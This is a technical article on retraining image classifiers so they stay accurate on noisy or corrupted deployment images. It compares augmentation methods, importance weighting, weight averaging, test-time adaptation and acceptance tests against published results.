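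Setting λ equal to π avoids the damage but achieves almost nothing, since the error on noisy images falls only to 27.1%. A representative share of noisy images is right for minimizing total error, but with only 2% of images noisy, that total depends mostly on clean images.

A classifier that could measure the noise in each image would not have to compromise between clean and noisy images. It could use a weight of 4 on clean images and 0.24 on noisy ones, which would give error rates of 1.3% and 13.3%, the best available on each kind, and a deployment error of 1.5%. A linear classifier can't do this because its weights are the same for every image. A deep network can in principle, because its early layers can respond to noise and change what the later layers use. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much accuracy real networks lose.

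### Too many corrupted images

The losses in published experiments are much smaller than those in the two-feature example. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that applies random filters, smooth distortions and random colour changes to images, then blends the results with the original, as AugMix does. The table compares this method with others for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 and a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet.

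| Training | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0% | 49.7% | 76.1% | 38.1% |
| AugMix | 88.7% | 60.7% | 77.5% | 48.3% |
| DeepAugment | 86.3% | 67.7% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| PRIME | 85.9% | 71.6% | 77.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepAugment with PRIME | 84.9% | 74.9% | 75.5% | 59.9% |

On ImageNet-100, DeepAugment with PRIME gains 25.2 points of accuracy on corrupted images and loses 3.1 on clean ones, so it reduces the total error if π, the share of deployment images that are corrupted, is above 3.1 / (3.1 + 25.2), or 11%. On the full ImageNet it loses 0.6 points on clean images, and the threshold falls to about 3%. AugMix improves both accuracies on both datasets, so it is worth using at any π. These thresholds assume that the corruptions in deployment are like those in ImageNet-C, which is often a poor assumption.

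Modas and colleagues also varied the share of altered images. They made between one and ten altered copies of each training photograph in advance and trained on the copies and the originals, so the altered share ranged from 50% to 91%. They made proportionally fewer passes through the larger training sets to keep the number of weight updates the same. Accuracy on clean images stayed almost constant, at about 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on ImageNet-100, even though the network trained on each original far less often. Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images rose from 65% with one copy to 67.2% with four, and improved very slowly after that.

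This is good evidence that a large λ need not hurt, but the alterations were mild. PRIME blends each altered image with the original in random proportions, so some copies are nearly clean. The experiment also provides no evidence about shares between 0% and 50%, where a developer who wants to match a small π would work.

The strength of the alteration mattered more. Modas and colleagues multiplied all the strengths in PRIME by a common factor and retrained the network for each factor. Up to a certain strength, corrupted accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell. Beyond it, both fell slightly. The best factor was about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on ImageNet-100, so settings chosen for one dataset can be much too strong for another.

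Plain noise shows the same pattern with larger losses. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), Siedel, Vock and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with uniform noise of different maximum strengths, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The figures are averages over 20 training runs.

| Strength of training noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise of strength 0.106 |
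|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 59.3% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 67.5% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| 0.106 | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% |

The small rise in clean accuracy at 0.02 is not statistically significant, but the later fall of almost 10 points is large. For test noise of strength 0.106, the best training noise was 0.07. The classifier trained at 0.07 did as well on the noisy images as the one trained at 0.106, and it was 2.5 points more accurate on clean ones. A developer who knows how strong the noise is in deployment should therefore also try training with somewhat weaker noise.

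The two classifiers trained with the strongest noise were more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. One explanation is that clean images had become unfamiliar to them. Another, suggested by Siedel and colleagues, is that misclassified images tend to lie close to the boundary between labels, so random noise can push them back to the correct side.

Corrupting the training data too heavily can also reduce the robustness gained from retraining. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small language model fine-tuned on partly corrupted sequences. The model's accuracy on clean sequences was 99.7% after training with 50% of the content corrupted, 92.2% with 70%, and 60.0% with 90%, and the heavier corruption also gave smaller gains in robustness. For images, *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (Dai and Berleant,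 2021) found that training a ResNet-50 only on corrupted images lowered its average accuracy over 69 test sets, 68 of them corrupted. The study used only 500 training images per set, though, so this is weak evidence about training at normal scale.

### Corruptions unlike the real ones

Even if λ equals π, the training set is unrepresentative if its corruptions differ from those in deployment. In the two-feature example, suppose that the developer trains on images with noise in the fine detail, but the corruption in deployment is fog, which adds 4 to the variance of the outline instead. The original classifier, with a weight of 4 on fine detail, has an error rate of about 5% in fog. The classifier retrained on half noisy images relies on the outline, and its error rate in fog is about 24%. Retraining has therefore increased the error rate on both clean images and the corrupted images that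 the classifier receives in deployment.

Real networks show a milder version of this effect when training on noise lowers their accuracy on foggy images and images with altered contrast. Retraining on mismatched data can also fail to help, as when AugMix and DeepAugment raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C but not on the studio photographs.

A developer who has some corrupted photographs from deployment can train a program to imitate the corruption. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares this approach with AugMix on traffic signs in snow and rain, and argues that corruption learned from data can be closer to real conditions than corruption from a hand-written formula. That is plausible, but learned corruption can only be as representative as the photographs it was learned from. A program trained only on photographs from one snowy week, for example, will imitate the conditions of that week.

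### Labels that no longer fit the image

Augmentation alters an image but keeps its label, which is wrong if the alteration removes what the label describes. The best evidence comes from cropping. Standard ImageNet training cuts a random rectangle from each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but still be labeled "car". "Wheel" is also an ImageNet label, so the classifier learns to label some wheels as cars.

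In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) studied which labels data augmentation harms. Switching from mild to strong cropping raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 74.7% to 76.8%, but lowered its accuracy on the 50 labels harmed most from 59.1% to 53.9%. The average still rose because accuracy improved on the other 950 labels.

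Part of the reported harm was an artefact of ImageNet's labels. Many photographs show objects from several classes, and some labels mean nearly the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 percentage points of accuracy, but this fell to 37 when the researchers accepted any label that fitted the picture, and none of those lost more than 11 points. For "barn spider", accuracy on the original labels fell from 63% to 47%, but when other suitable labels counted as correct, accuracy was highest with the strongest cropping.

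The remaining errors were real. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the main confusions on the most affected classes by type, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable. About 53% were between similar kinds of object, such as a frying pan and a wok, 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 16% were between nearly identical labels. The other 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow. These errors are the most worrying because users would find them hardest to excuse.

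A test of possible remedies supports this explanation. An earlier group had stopped the random cropping for the classes that lost accuracy ("wheel" in the example). Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced it for the classes that the classifier wrongly chose more often, such as "car".

| Cropping during training | All classes | The 50 harmed classes | The other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for all classes | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
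| Mild for all classes | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the classes that lost accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 classes chosen wrongly too often | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Protecting the pictures of wheels worsened the results because the crops labelled "car" still looked like wheels. Changing the pictures of cars recovered almost half of the loss and worsened the average only slightly.

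These experiments covered cropping, colour changes and blends of operations rather than noise, but heavy noise or blur could plausibly have the same effect. If blur removes the markings that separate two breeds of dog, the training set will contain nearly identical images with different labels. The classifier can't learn to tell these images apart, and it may start to favour one breed on sharp photographs too. A developer can check for this by comparing, before and after retraining, how many images of each label the classifier misses and how many others it wrongly gives that label.

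*Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) shows that, in the extreme case, aggressive crops of CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes can come out entirely black or white. A classifier trained on labelled black images can at best learn how common each label is among them. If 70% of them are labelled "deer", it will learn to answer "deer" with 70% confidence when the camera's lens cap is on, which undoes the effort to make it refuse such images.

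### A changed mix of classes

Developers often label the images that a classifier got wrong and add them to the training set. This changes the mix of classes among the corrupted images and can teach the classifier something false.

Suppose a wildlife camera takes 1,000 noisy pictures, of which 900 show deer and 100 show foxes. The classifier's answers are:

| Animal in the picture | Labelled "deer" | Labelled "fox" |
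|---|---|---|
| Deer | 810 | 90 |
| Fox | 60 | 40 |

The developer adds only the 150 misclassified pictures to the training set. Foxes make up 40% of these pictures but 10% of the noisy pictures in deployment. If the training set had few noisy pictures before, the retrained classifier will label too many noisy pictures as foxes.

A more serious problem is that the developer added only noisy pictures that the classifier got wrong. Of the 870 noisy pictures it labelled "deer", 60 (about 7%) show a fox, but all of the ones the developer added do. Among the new images, the right label for a noisy picture that looks like a deer is therefore always "fox", which breaks the assumption of covariate shift. Matching the amount and type of noise can't fix this, because the selection depends on the label itself. The developer also has to add noisy pictures that the classifier got right, which a random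 sample of noisy pictures provides.

### Why correctly labelled images can still raise the error

A training set with none of these problems except a high λ can still make the classifier less accurate on clean images, even if some classifier would be perfect on both clean and noisy images. Siedel and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 probably allows such a classifier. Its two closest images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value. Noise of up to half that, 0.106, can't turn one into the other, so in principle a classifier could label every image correctly with and without the noise. Yet training with noise of that strength lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 5 percentage points.

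Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, offer an explanation that depends on having too little data. They start with a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of three features. Many sets of weights fit a small training set perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and 2. The only training example has the features (0, 0, 1) and the correct answer 2. This example fixes the third weight at 2 but doesn't constrain the other two, so training sets them to 0. The first weight is then off by 1, and the second is correct.

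If we now add an example with the features (1, 1, 0) and its correct answer, 1, the first two weights must add up to 1. The smallest such weights are 0.5 and 0.5. This halves the error in the first weight but creates an error of 0.5 in the second.

Which model is better depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary use. If both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, retraining on the one correct example lowers the average squared error from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the second feature instead has a variance of 10, retraining raises the error from 1 to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75.

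The general result has the same form. Let v be the change in the weights caused by the extra examples, w the error that remains in them, with its sign chosen so that v + w is the original error, and Σ the table of variances and covariances of the features. Then

error before − error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The first term, which is never negative, is what the model gains from the new information. The second measures the damage from fitting that information in a way that disturbs other weights, and it can be negative. In the example, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75. The researchers prove that the damage is zero if the features all vary equally and independently, or if the training examples cover every direction in which the features can vary.

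They also illustrate this effect with a smooth curve fitted to points on a staircase, where most of the points lie on a few steps. A straight line fits the staircase well overall. Adding correct points just to the left and right of each training point forces the curve to be flat there. This improves the fit near the training points but makes the curve swing far from the staircase where there are few points.

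On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and that the gap shrank as the training set grew, as their explanation predicts. Adding previously unlabelled images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, brought clean accuracy back up to 91.8%. Training on rotated and shifted images raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to about 95%, and raised accuracy on the worst of many rotations and shifts from 0.2% to around 70%.

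This explanation and the two-feature example lead to different advice. More varied images should help if the classifier can represent a rule that works well for both kinds of image but has too few images to find it. If it can't represent such a rule, more data won't help, but a more capable model might. The theory covers linear models, and the experiments mainly cover adversarial perturbations, so a developer can't tell in advance which explanation applies to noise. A reasonable check is to retrain on half of the available photographs and then on all of them. If the loss of clean accuracy is noticeably smaller with the full set, collecting more photographs will probably reduce it further.

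### When unrepresentative images help

Many of the most useful augmentations produce images that no camera would take, even though the argument so far gives reason to make training images resemble deployment images as closely as possible. Blanking out a square of an image, or averaging several altered copies of it, can improve accuracy on ordinary photographs because it makes the training images harder to memorise. This effect is called regularisation.

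Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, measured the two sides of this with 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Affinity measures how familiar the altered images are to a classifier trained on clean ones:

affinity = accuracy on altered images − accuracy on clean images

If a classifier trained on clean images scores 90% on them and 72% on altered ones, the alteration's affinity is −18 points. An affinity of zero means the alteration doesn't change the classifier's accuracy. Diversity is the final training loss with the augmentation. It is higher when the altered images are too varied for the network to fit them all closely.

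Neither affinity nor diversity alone was enough to predict which augmentations would help. Rotating half of the images by 45 degrees, blanking out a 16-pixel square, and some combinations of mirroring, cropping and blanking all had an affinity below −15 points, but still raised clean accuracy by more than 2 points over the 89.7% from ordinary training. Augmentations with higher affinity did better than others with the same diversity, and more diversity generally helped when affinity was the same. Images with no content left are the hardest to fit, so high diversity alone can't be the goal.

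The benefit depended on generating new versions of each photograph throughout training. When the researchers altered each image only once and reused that version, almost every augmentation gave lower accuracy than no augmentation. A developer who replaces the originals with a fixed set of noisy copies therefore makes the training set less representative of deployment without adding the variety that produced the benefit.

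With real training sets, a moderate amount of unrealistic alteration can improve clean accuracy, as AugMix did on ImageNet. This is a serious objection to judging a training set only by its resemblance to deployment. The two-feature example can't show the benefit because it assumes unlimited data, which leaves nothing to memorise. Not every kind of noise training helps, though, since the gain from variety has to outweigh the loss from the mismatch. In Siedel and colleagues' experiments, it clearly didn't at high noise strengths.

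#### Switching augmentation off

Variety seems to matter most early in training, so the developer can train on altered images first and finish on clean ones. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tried this with many augmentations. Turning every image upside down throughout training lowered accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so for only the first third of training gave slightly higher final accuracy than ordinary training.

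Only part of this gain comes from correcting the mismatch. Mirroring every image and then turning the mirroring off at the right time gave better results than mirroring half of the images throughout, probably because the unmirrored photographs were new to the network. The best time to stop varied between augmentations and was not always near the end of training. The researchers chose it by trying several stopping times, and on ImageNet they compared these using the test images, which makes those gains look somewhat larger than they are.

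Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues judged the results by clean accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy on corrupted images remains after the switch. Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can stay robust if the change is gradual. They used adversarial training without labels, in which strong augmentation made the training images about six times as distant from the test images as mild augmentation did. No fixed strength worked well, and a medium one gave 41.8% accuracy on adversarial images. Slowly reducing the augmentation from a strong setting, with an extra stage of training at the end, gave 46.5%.

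If most deployment images are noisy, the order should probably be reversed. *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) describes training DINOv2 for 140 passes on denoised images, then 60 on noisy ones. This model labelled noisy images more accurately than one trained on noisy images for all 200 passes, at every type and level of noise tested. Both orders end with the kind of image the test uses, which suggests that representativeness matters more at the end of training than at the start.

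### Whether large pretrained models avoid the conflict

A large network should be better able to treat clean and noisy images differently, and one trained on web images has already been trained on many corruptions, so retraining may reduce its clean accuracy less. The most direct recent evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who retrained a large vision transformer on LAION-C distortions. It lost only 0.6 points of accuracy on ordinary images, though with just 16 easy categories. On all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the filter-selection method in *Suppress and Diversify* lowered ConvNeXt's clean accuracy by 1.1 points. A strong network can therefore still lose clean accuracy when it is made more robust, although this method differs from training on corrupted images.

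A smaller conflict doesn't by itself make retraining worthwhile, because large models also have less to gain from it. *MoPET* (2026) reports tests of models such as CLIP and DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, after fine-tuning on clean medical images. Corruption lowered their accuracy by a median of about 8 points. If retraining recovered all 8 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points, it would reduce the total error when π is above 7%. In the most robust combination tested, DINOv3 with all of its weights fine-tuned, corruption lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 12%.

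The fine-tuning method made a large difference in these tests. The same DINOv3 model lost 29.9 points under corruption when fine-tuned with AdaptFormer, which trains small added modules instead of the whole network. The differences between the pretrained models were not statistically significant. Someone adapting a large model should therefore compare several fine-tuning methods on clean images before adding corrupted ones, since a better method may recover much of the lost accuracy without changing the training distribution.

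## Retraining while keeping accuracy on ordinary images

A developer can often make a classifier more accurate on corrupted images with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. The easiest ways to limit that loss are to finish training on clean images and to average the weights of the old and new classifiers. The experiments supporting these methods mostly involved distribution shifts other than noise, so carefully comparing the old and new classifiers on deployment images matters more than which method the developer chooses.

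### The procedure

1. Estimate π from the deployment logs. Draw images at random and have people record which are corrupted, in what way and how badly.
2. Label this sample and divide it in two. Use one part to choose settings, and leave the other untouched until the final comparison. Images from the same video or the same night should all go into one part. Decide now which results would rule out the new classifier.
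3. Choose the training share λ. Try several values, such as 5%, 20% and 50%, with corruptions like those in the sample.
4. Retrain, usually by fine-tuning the existing classifier, and keep the original photographs in the training set.
5. Compare the old and new classifiers on the untouched part of the sample.
6. Release the new classifier in stages, with the old one ready to take over again.
7. Keep labelling small random samples after the release, because π and the kinds of corruption can change.

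### Choosing λ and weighting the loss

If π is 2% and half of the training images are corrupted, corrupted images have 25 times their deployment share in the training loss. Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, multiplies the loss on each image by one of these weights:

weight of a corrupted image = π / λ = 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04

weight of a clean image = (1 − π) / (1 − λ) = 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96

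If 2% of the images in deployment are corrupted, a training loss of 0.98 × clean loss + 0.02 × corrupted loss matches the average loss in deployment. If an error on a corrupted image does ten times as much harm as an error on a clean one, the developer can multiply the weight on the corrupted loss by ten, to 0.2.

The method assumes that the estimate of π is right and that the corrupted training images resemble the corrupted images in deployment. If the training images have noise and the deployment images have fog, weighting can't correct the mismatch. A full correction may also undo most of the benefit of retraining, as in the two-feature example, where training with 2% noisy images hardly helped on noisy images.

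In large networks, the weights on training images may also stop having any effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled "dog". After 1,000 passes through the training set, ordinary networks trained with very different class weights labelled about the same number of images "dog".

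The explanation lies in what happens once a network labels every training image correctly. The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap, g, between the score of the correct label and the score of the other. When g is large, the loss on an image is about e^(−g). With a weight w, it becomes

w × e^(−g) = e^(−(g − ln w))

A weight w therefore acts like a fixed change of ln w in the gap. The weights 1.96 and 0.04 differ by a factor of 49, and ln 49 is 3.9, which is large when a typical gap is 5 but negligible once the gap has grown to 100. Earlier researchers had proved that in linear networks the boundary between the labels approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends on where the training images lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) extended the theory to deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

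Penalising large network weights (L2 regularisation) and batch normalisation each restored some of the effect, but it is hard to know what penalty strength would produce the intended balance. Leaving out some images of one class did change the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

These experiments weighted classes rather than clean and corrupted images, and the effect of the weights took a long time to fade. A language model that people usually fine-tune for three or four passes over the data needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. Importance weights may therefore still work in a short fine-tuning run. They should also keep some effect if the corrupted images are too damaged for the network to fit them all.

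If a program corrupts images afresh for each batch, lowering λ changes the average loss in the same way as lowering their weight, so the developer can try several values of λ instead of adjusting weights. If the collection of corrupted photographs is fixed, leaving some out is probably more reliable than giving them all less weight, although it reduces variety.

### Finishing on clean images

Another way to correct the mix is to end training on images like those in deployment. The experiments on switching augmentation off support this. He, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested a simple version in *Data Augmentation Revisited*. They trained networks with strong augmentation, such as Mixup, which averages pairs of images and their labels, then trained them a little longer at a small step size with only ordinary crops and flips.

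On CIFAR-100, training an 18-layer ResNet for 50 extra passes after turning off Mixup raised its accuracy by 1.9 points. The gains on ImageNet were only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Longer training doesn't explain the improvement, because stopping Mixup before the end of a run of fixed length also helped. Weakening the augmentation gradually worked no better than stopping it at once.

He and colleagues tested their networks on ordinary images and did not train on noise, so a developer can't assume that a network will stay accurate on corrupted images after the final stage of training on clean ones. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used the same order with adversarial perturbations. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network, scored 81.7% on clean images after ordinary training and 78.2% after training only on perturbed images. Finishing on clean images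 raised its score to 81.5%. The larger EfficientNet-B7, trained in the same order, scored 0.3 points higher than it did with ordinary training. The researchers suspected that the clean stage partly overwrote what the networks had learned from the perturbed images.

The developer should therefore save a copy of the classifier after each clean pass, measure each copy's accuracy on clean and corrupted images, and keep the copy with the lowest expected cost.

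### Correcting the size of objects

Training and deployment images can also differ because of how a program crops them. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) showed that standard ImageNet training makes objects look larger than they do in testing. The training program takes random crops that are on average about 71% as wide as the picture and resizes them to 224 pixels across. The test program resizes the whole picture to 256 pixels across and keeps the central 224. An object therefore appears about 0.8 times as large in testing as in training (0.71 × 256 / 224).

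Larger test images correct this. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.4%, without retraining, when the researchers tested it on images 288 pixels wide instead of 224. Accuracy reached 79.0% at 384 pixels after they fine-tuned only the last layers on images prepared the same way as the test images. Larger images take more computation, since an image 288 pixels wide has about 1.7 times as many pixels as one 224 pixels wide.

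The gain of 1.4 points is larger than the drop in clean accuracy that many methods for corrupted images cause. The cropping and resizing are worth checking first, although a more recent training recipe may already correct the mismatch.

### Separate normalisation for each kind of image

Batch normalisation, a step in many image networks, rescales each feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. During training it uses the current batch's average and standard deviation, and in deployment it uses values saved from training. Mixing clean and noisy images in a batch can make these values wrong for both kinds. For example, if a feature averages 2 on clean images and 6 on noisy ones, its average over an equal mix is 4.

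Xie and colleagues designed AdvProp, a method that trains a network on both clean and adversarially perturbed images. The network keeps separate normalisation values for each kind of image but uses the same weights for both in all its other layers. After training, the developer discards the values for perturbed images, so the finished classifier is no larger than one trained only on clean images. The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet.

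| Network | Clean images only | Both kinds, shared values | Both kinds, separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Separate values turned a loss in clean accuracy into a gain for both ResNets. They made almost no difference to EfficientNet-B7's clean accuracy but lowered its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, which was 59.4 after ordinary training, 56.0 with shared values and 52.9 with separate ones.

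The same method would plausibly work for noise, since mixed batches cause the same problem there, but these experiments used adversarial perturbations. Adding noise takes almost no computation, while computing adversarial perturbations makes training much slower. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) aims to reduce this slowdown. The method also needs batch normalisation, which most vision transformers lack.

### Staying close to the old classifier

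Fine-tuning changes the weights of a classifier that already works on ordinary images, so one remedy is to go only part of the way. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average the two sets of weights, a method they call WiSE-FT:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × new weight

With α = 0.5, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 during fine-tuning is set to 0.4. The result is a single classifier that runs as fast as the original or the fine-tuned model. The researchers tested this on a large version of CLIP that they fine-tuned on ImageNet.

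| Classifier | ImageNet | Average of five natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The average beat both original classifiers on both measures. On wildlife photographs from new places, the method also scored 6.2 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

Averaging works only if one classifier started from the other's weights. Two networks trained from separate random starts arrange their features differently, and their average is no better than guessing. The experiments also covered natural shifts, such as sketches and new photographs, and used an old model that was strong on the shifted images. When a developer retrains on noise, the old classifier is instead better on clean images and the new one on corrupted images. The method doesn't depend on which classifier is better on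 which images, but the developer should test it on this case before relying on it. Testing takes little work because trying another α requires no training. If the network has batch normalisation, the developer should recompute the saved means and variances after averaging.

The same study shows that accuracy on clean images is a poor guide for choosing fine-tuning settings. Two step sizes gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy on the shifted images differed by as much as 8 points.

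A newer method uses the loss to limit how much the model changes. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 20,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs and compressed copies of them. One part of the loss penalized differences between the features of a photograph and those of its compressed copy. The other, with weight w, penalized differences between the new and old models' features for each clean photograph. With w = 1, compression changed the features less than before fine-tuning, and clean accuracy hardly changed on ImageNet or on photographs of food. With w = 0, clean accuracy fell, and w = 5 kept the features too close to the old ones. The study measured success by feature similarity, so a developer would still have to check accuracy on compressed images. The method is attractive because it needs no labels, and deployment logs contain many unlabelled images.

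### Alternatives to retraining

Some remedies don't change the classifier's weights. One is noise removal, but running it on every image made ResNet-50 worse on ImageNet-C as a whole. It makes more sense to run it only on noisy images, which a program can often identify from the camera's ISO setting. Accuracy on clean images then changes only when the program wrongly flags one as noisy. The program could instead send noisy images to a retrained copy of the classifier and all others to the original, though this requires storing two models.

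Taking better images is often the best solution. A brighter lamp, a clean lens or a larger sensor helps both the classifier and anyone who checks its answers. Choosing among several camera settings can also help greatly, as it did in the tests on photographs of prints.

#### Updating the normalisation values

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed the batch normalisation values on corrupted images, which requires no labels. For a batch of n images, they mixed the saved and new averages:

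average used = N / (N + n) × saved average + n / (N + n) × batch average

They handled the spread the same way. N sets how much weight the saved values get. With N = 16 and n = 8, a saved average of 2 and a batch average of 5 combine to give an average of 3.

ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight images, and to 50.7% with all the images of the same corruption and severity. These gains are as large as those from many retraining methods. A network already trained with DeepAugment and AugMix also improved, from 58.1% to 64.5%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reported a similar benefit at about the same time.

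The method assumes that many images in a row have the same corruption, as when dust settles on a lens. If 2% of images are noisy and they arrive at random, a noisy image in a batch of eight is the only noisy one 87% of the time, so the batch average contains almost no information about the noise. The benefit also disappeared in networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and the largest network's mean corruption error rose slightly, from 45.7 to 47.3.

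#### Adapting the weights during use

Test-time adaptation updates some of a classifier's weights as unlabelled images arrive. One method, Tent, adjusts them after each batch to make the predictions more confident. Where the predictions are wrong, this makes the classifier more confident in its errors, and those errors affect the next adjustment.

The danger did not show up in short tests. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built runs of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one corruption gradually changes into another. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on the usual test and on the long runs of medium difficulty.

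| Method | Usual test | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Updated normalisation values only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb, with regular resets | 46.5% | 38.9% |

CoTTA almost doubled the accuracy on the usual test but ended far below the unadapted classifier on the long runs. EATA penalises large changes to the weights and did well here, but it made a vision transformer less accurate than it was without adaptation. RDumb resets all the weights to their original values after every 1,000 batches, and this crude method gave the best results.

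More recent work has found the same weakness in other methods. In many of them, one copy of the classifier (the student) learns from the predictions of another (the teacher), whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. A typical update sets each teacher weight to 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the student's. The original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000, so the student's errors eventually affect the teacher too.

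*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) evaluates four such methods on five long tests with two batch sizes. In 21 of the 40 cases, accuracy ended at least one point below that of the unadapted classifier. Keeping the teacher fixed at its original weights reduced this to three cases but also limited how far the student could improve. For example, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy on a long version of ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 35.4%. With batches of 64 images, the old reset method still had the highest average accuracy over the five tests, at 53.3%, compared with 50.4% for the best fixed-teacher method.

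These tests consist almost entirely of shifted images, so they provide little evidence about a camera whose pictures are 98% ordinary. Sójka and colleagues found that adaptation worked less well when images of the same class arrived together, as they would when a herd of deer stands in front of a wildlife camera. A developer who adapts a classifier during use should reset it regularly and keep comparing it with the unadapted version on labelled images.

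### Accepting or rejecting the new classifier

The earlier wildlife camera example shows how the comparison might work. In that example, 2% of the pictures are noisy, and an error on a noisy picture counts as much as ten errors on ordinary pictures. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier on noise and averages the old and new weights. The figures are invented, and the limits in the last column were set before retraining.

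| Test | Old | Retrained | Averaged | Reject the new classifier if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean pictures | 4.0% | 4.5% | 4.1% | it is over 0.3 points higher |
| Error on noisy pictures | 40% | 20% | 26% | it falls by less than 5 points |
| Error in fog, absent from training | 12% | 17% | 13% | it is over 2 points higher |
| Largest rise in error for one animal | – | 6 points | 2 points | it is over 3 points |
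| Weighted cost per 10,000 pictures | 1,192 | 841 | 922 | it is not lower |

The rule is to reject a new classifier that fails any row. The retrained classifier has the lowest weighted error, but it fails on clean pictures, fog and one of the animals. The averaged classifier passes every row. It also makes fewer total errors than the old one (454 versus 472 per 10,000 pictures), so the decision doesn't depend on the guess that errors on noisy pictures are ten times as bad.

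A developer who fully trusted the cost estimate would need only the last row. The other rows cover what the estimate leaves out, such as a foggy season that the sample missed. Fog has its own row because noise training has often lowered accuracy on it. The test pictures for that row should show real fog if possible.

The comparison has to allow for chance. Suppose that on 10,000 clean pictures, the new classifier alone is wrong on 55 and the old one alone on 45. Clean error has risen by 0.1 percentage points, give or take 0.2. The true rise could be as much as 0.3 points, so the new classifier just meets a limit of 0.3. With 2,000 pictures and the same rates, the margin would be 0.4 points, too wide to confirm that the rise is within that limit.

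To compare the error rates of two classifiers on the same pictures, people need to label only the pictures on which the classifiers disagree. Where both give the same label, both are right or both are wrong, so those pictures don't affect the difference in error. If the classifiers disagree on 300 of 10,000 pictures, labelling those 300 is enough to measure the difference, but not the error rate of either classifier.

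When many labels are tested, some will look worse by chance. If each label has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, a test of 1,000 labels will flag about 25 even when accuracy has not changed. The developer should test the flagged labels again on new pictures before rejecting the classifier.

Retraining changes the classifier's confidence as well as its predictions, so any confidence threshold for rejecting inputs needs to be reset, using a test set that includes black frames and other unrecognisable images.

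### Releasing and monitoring it

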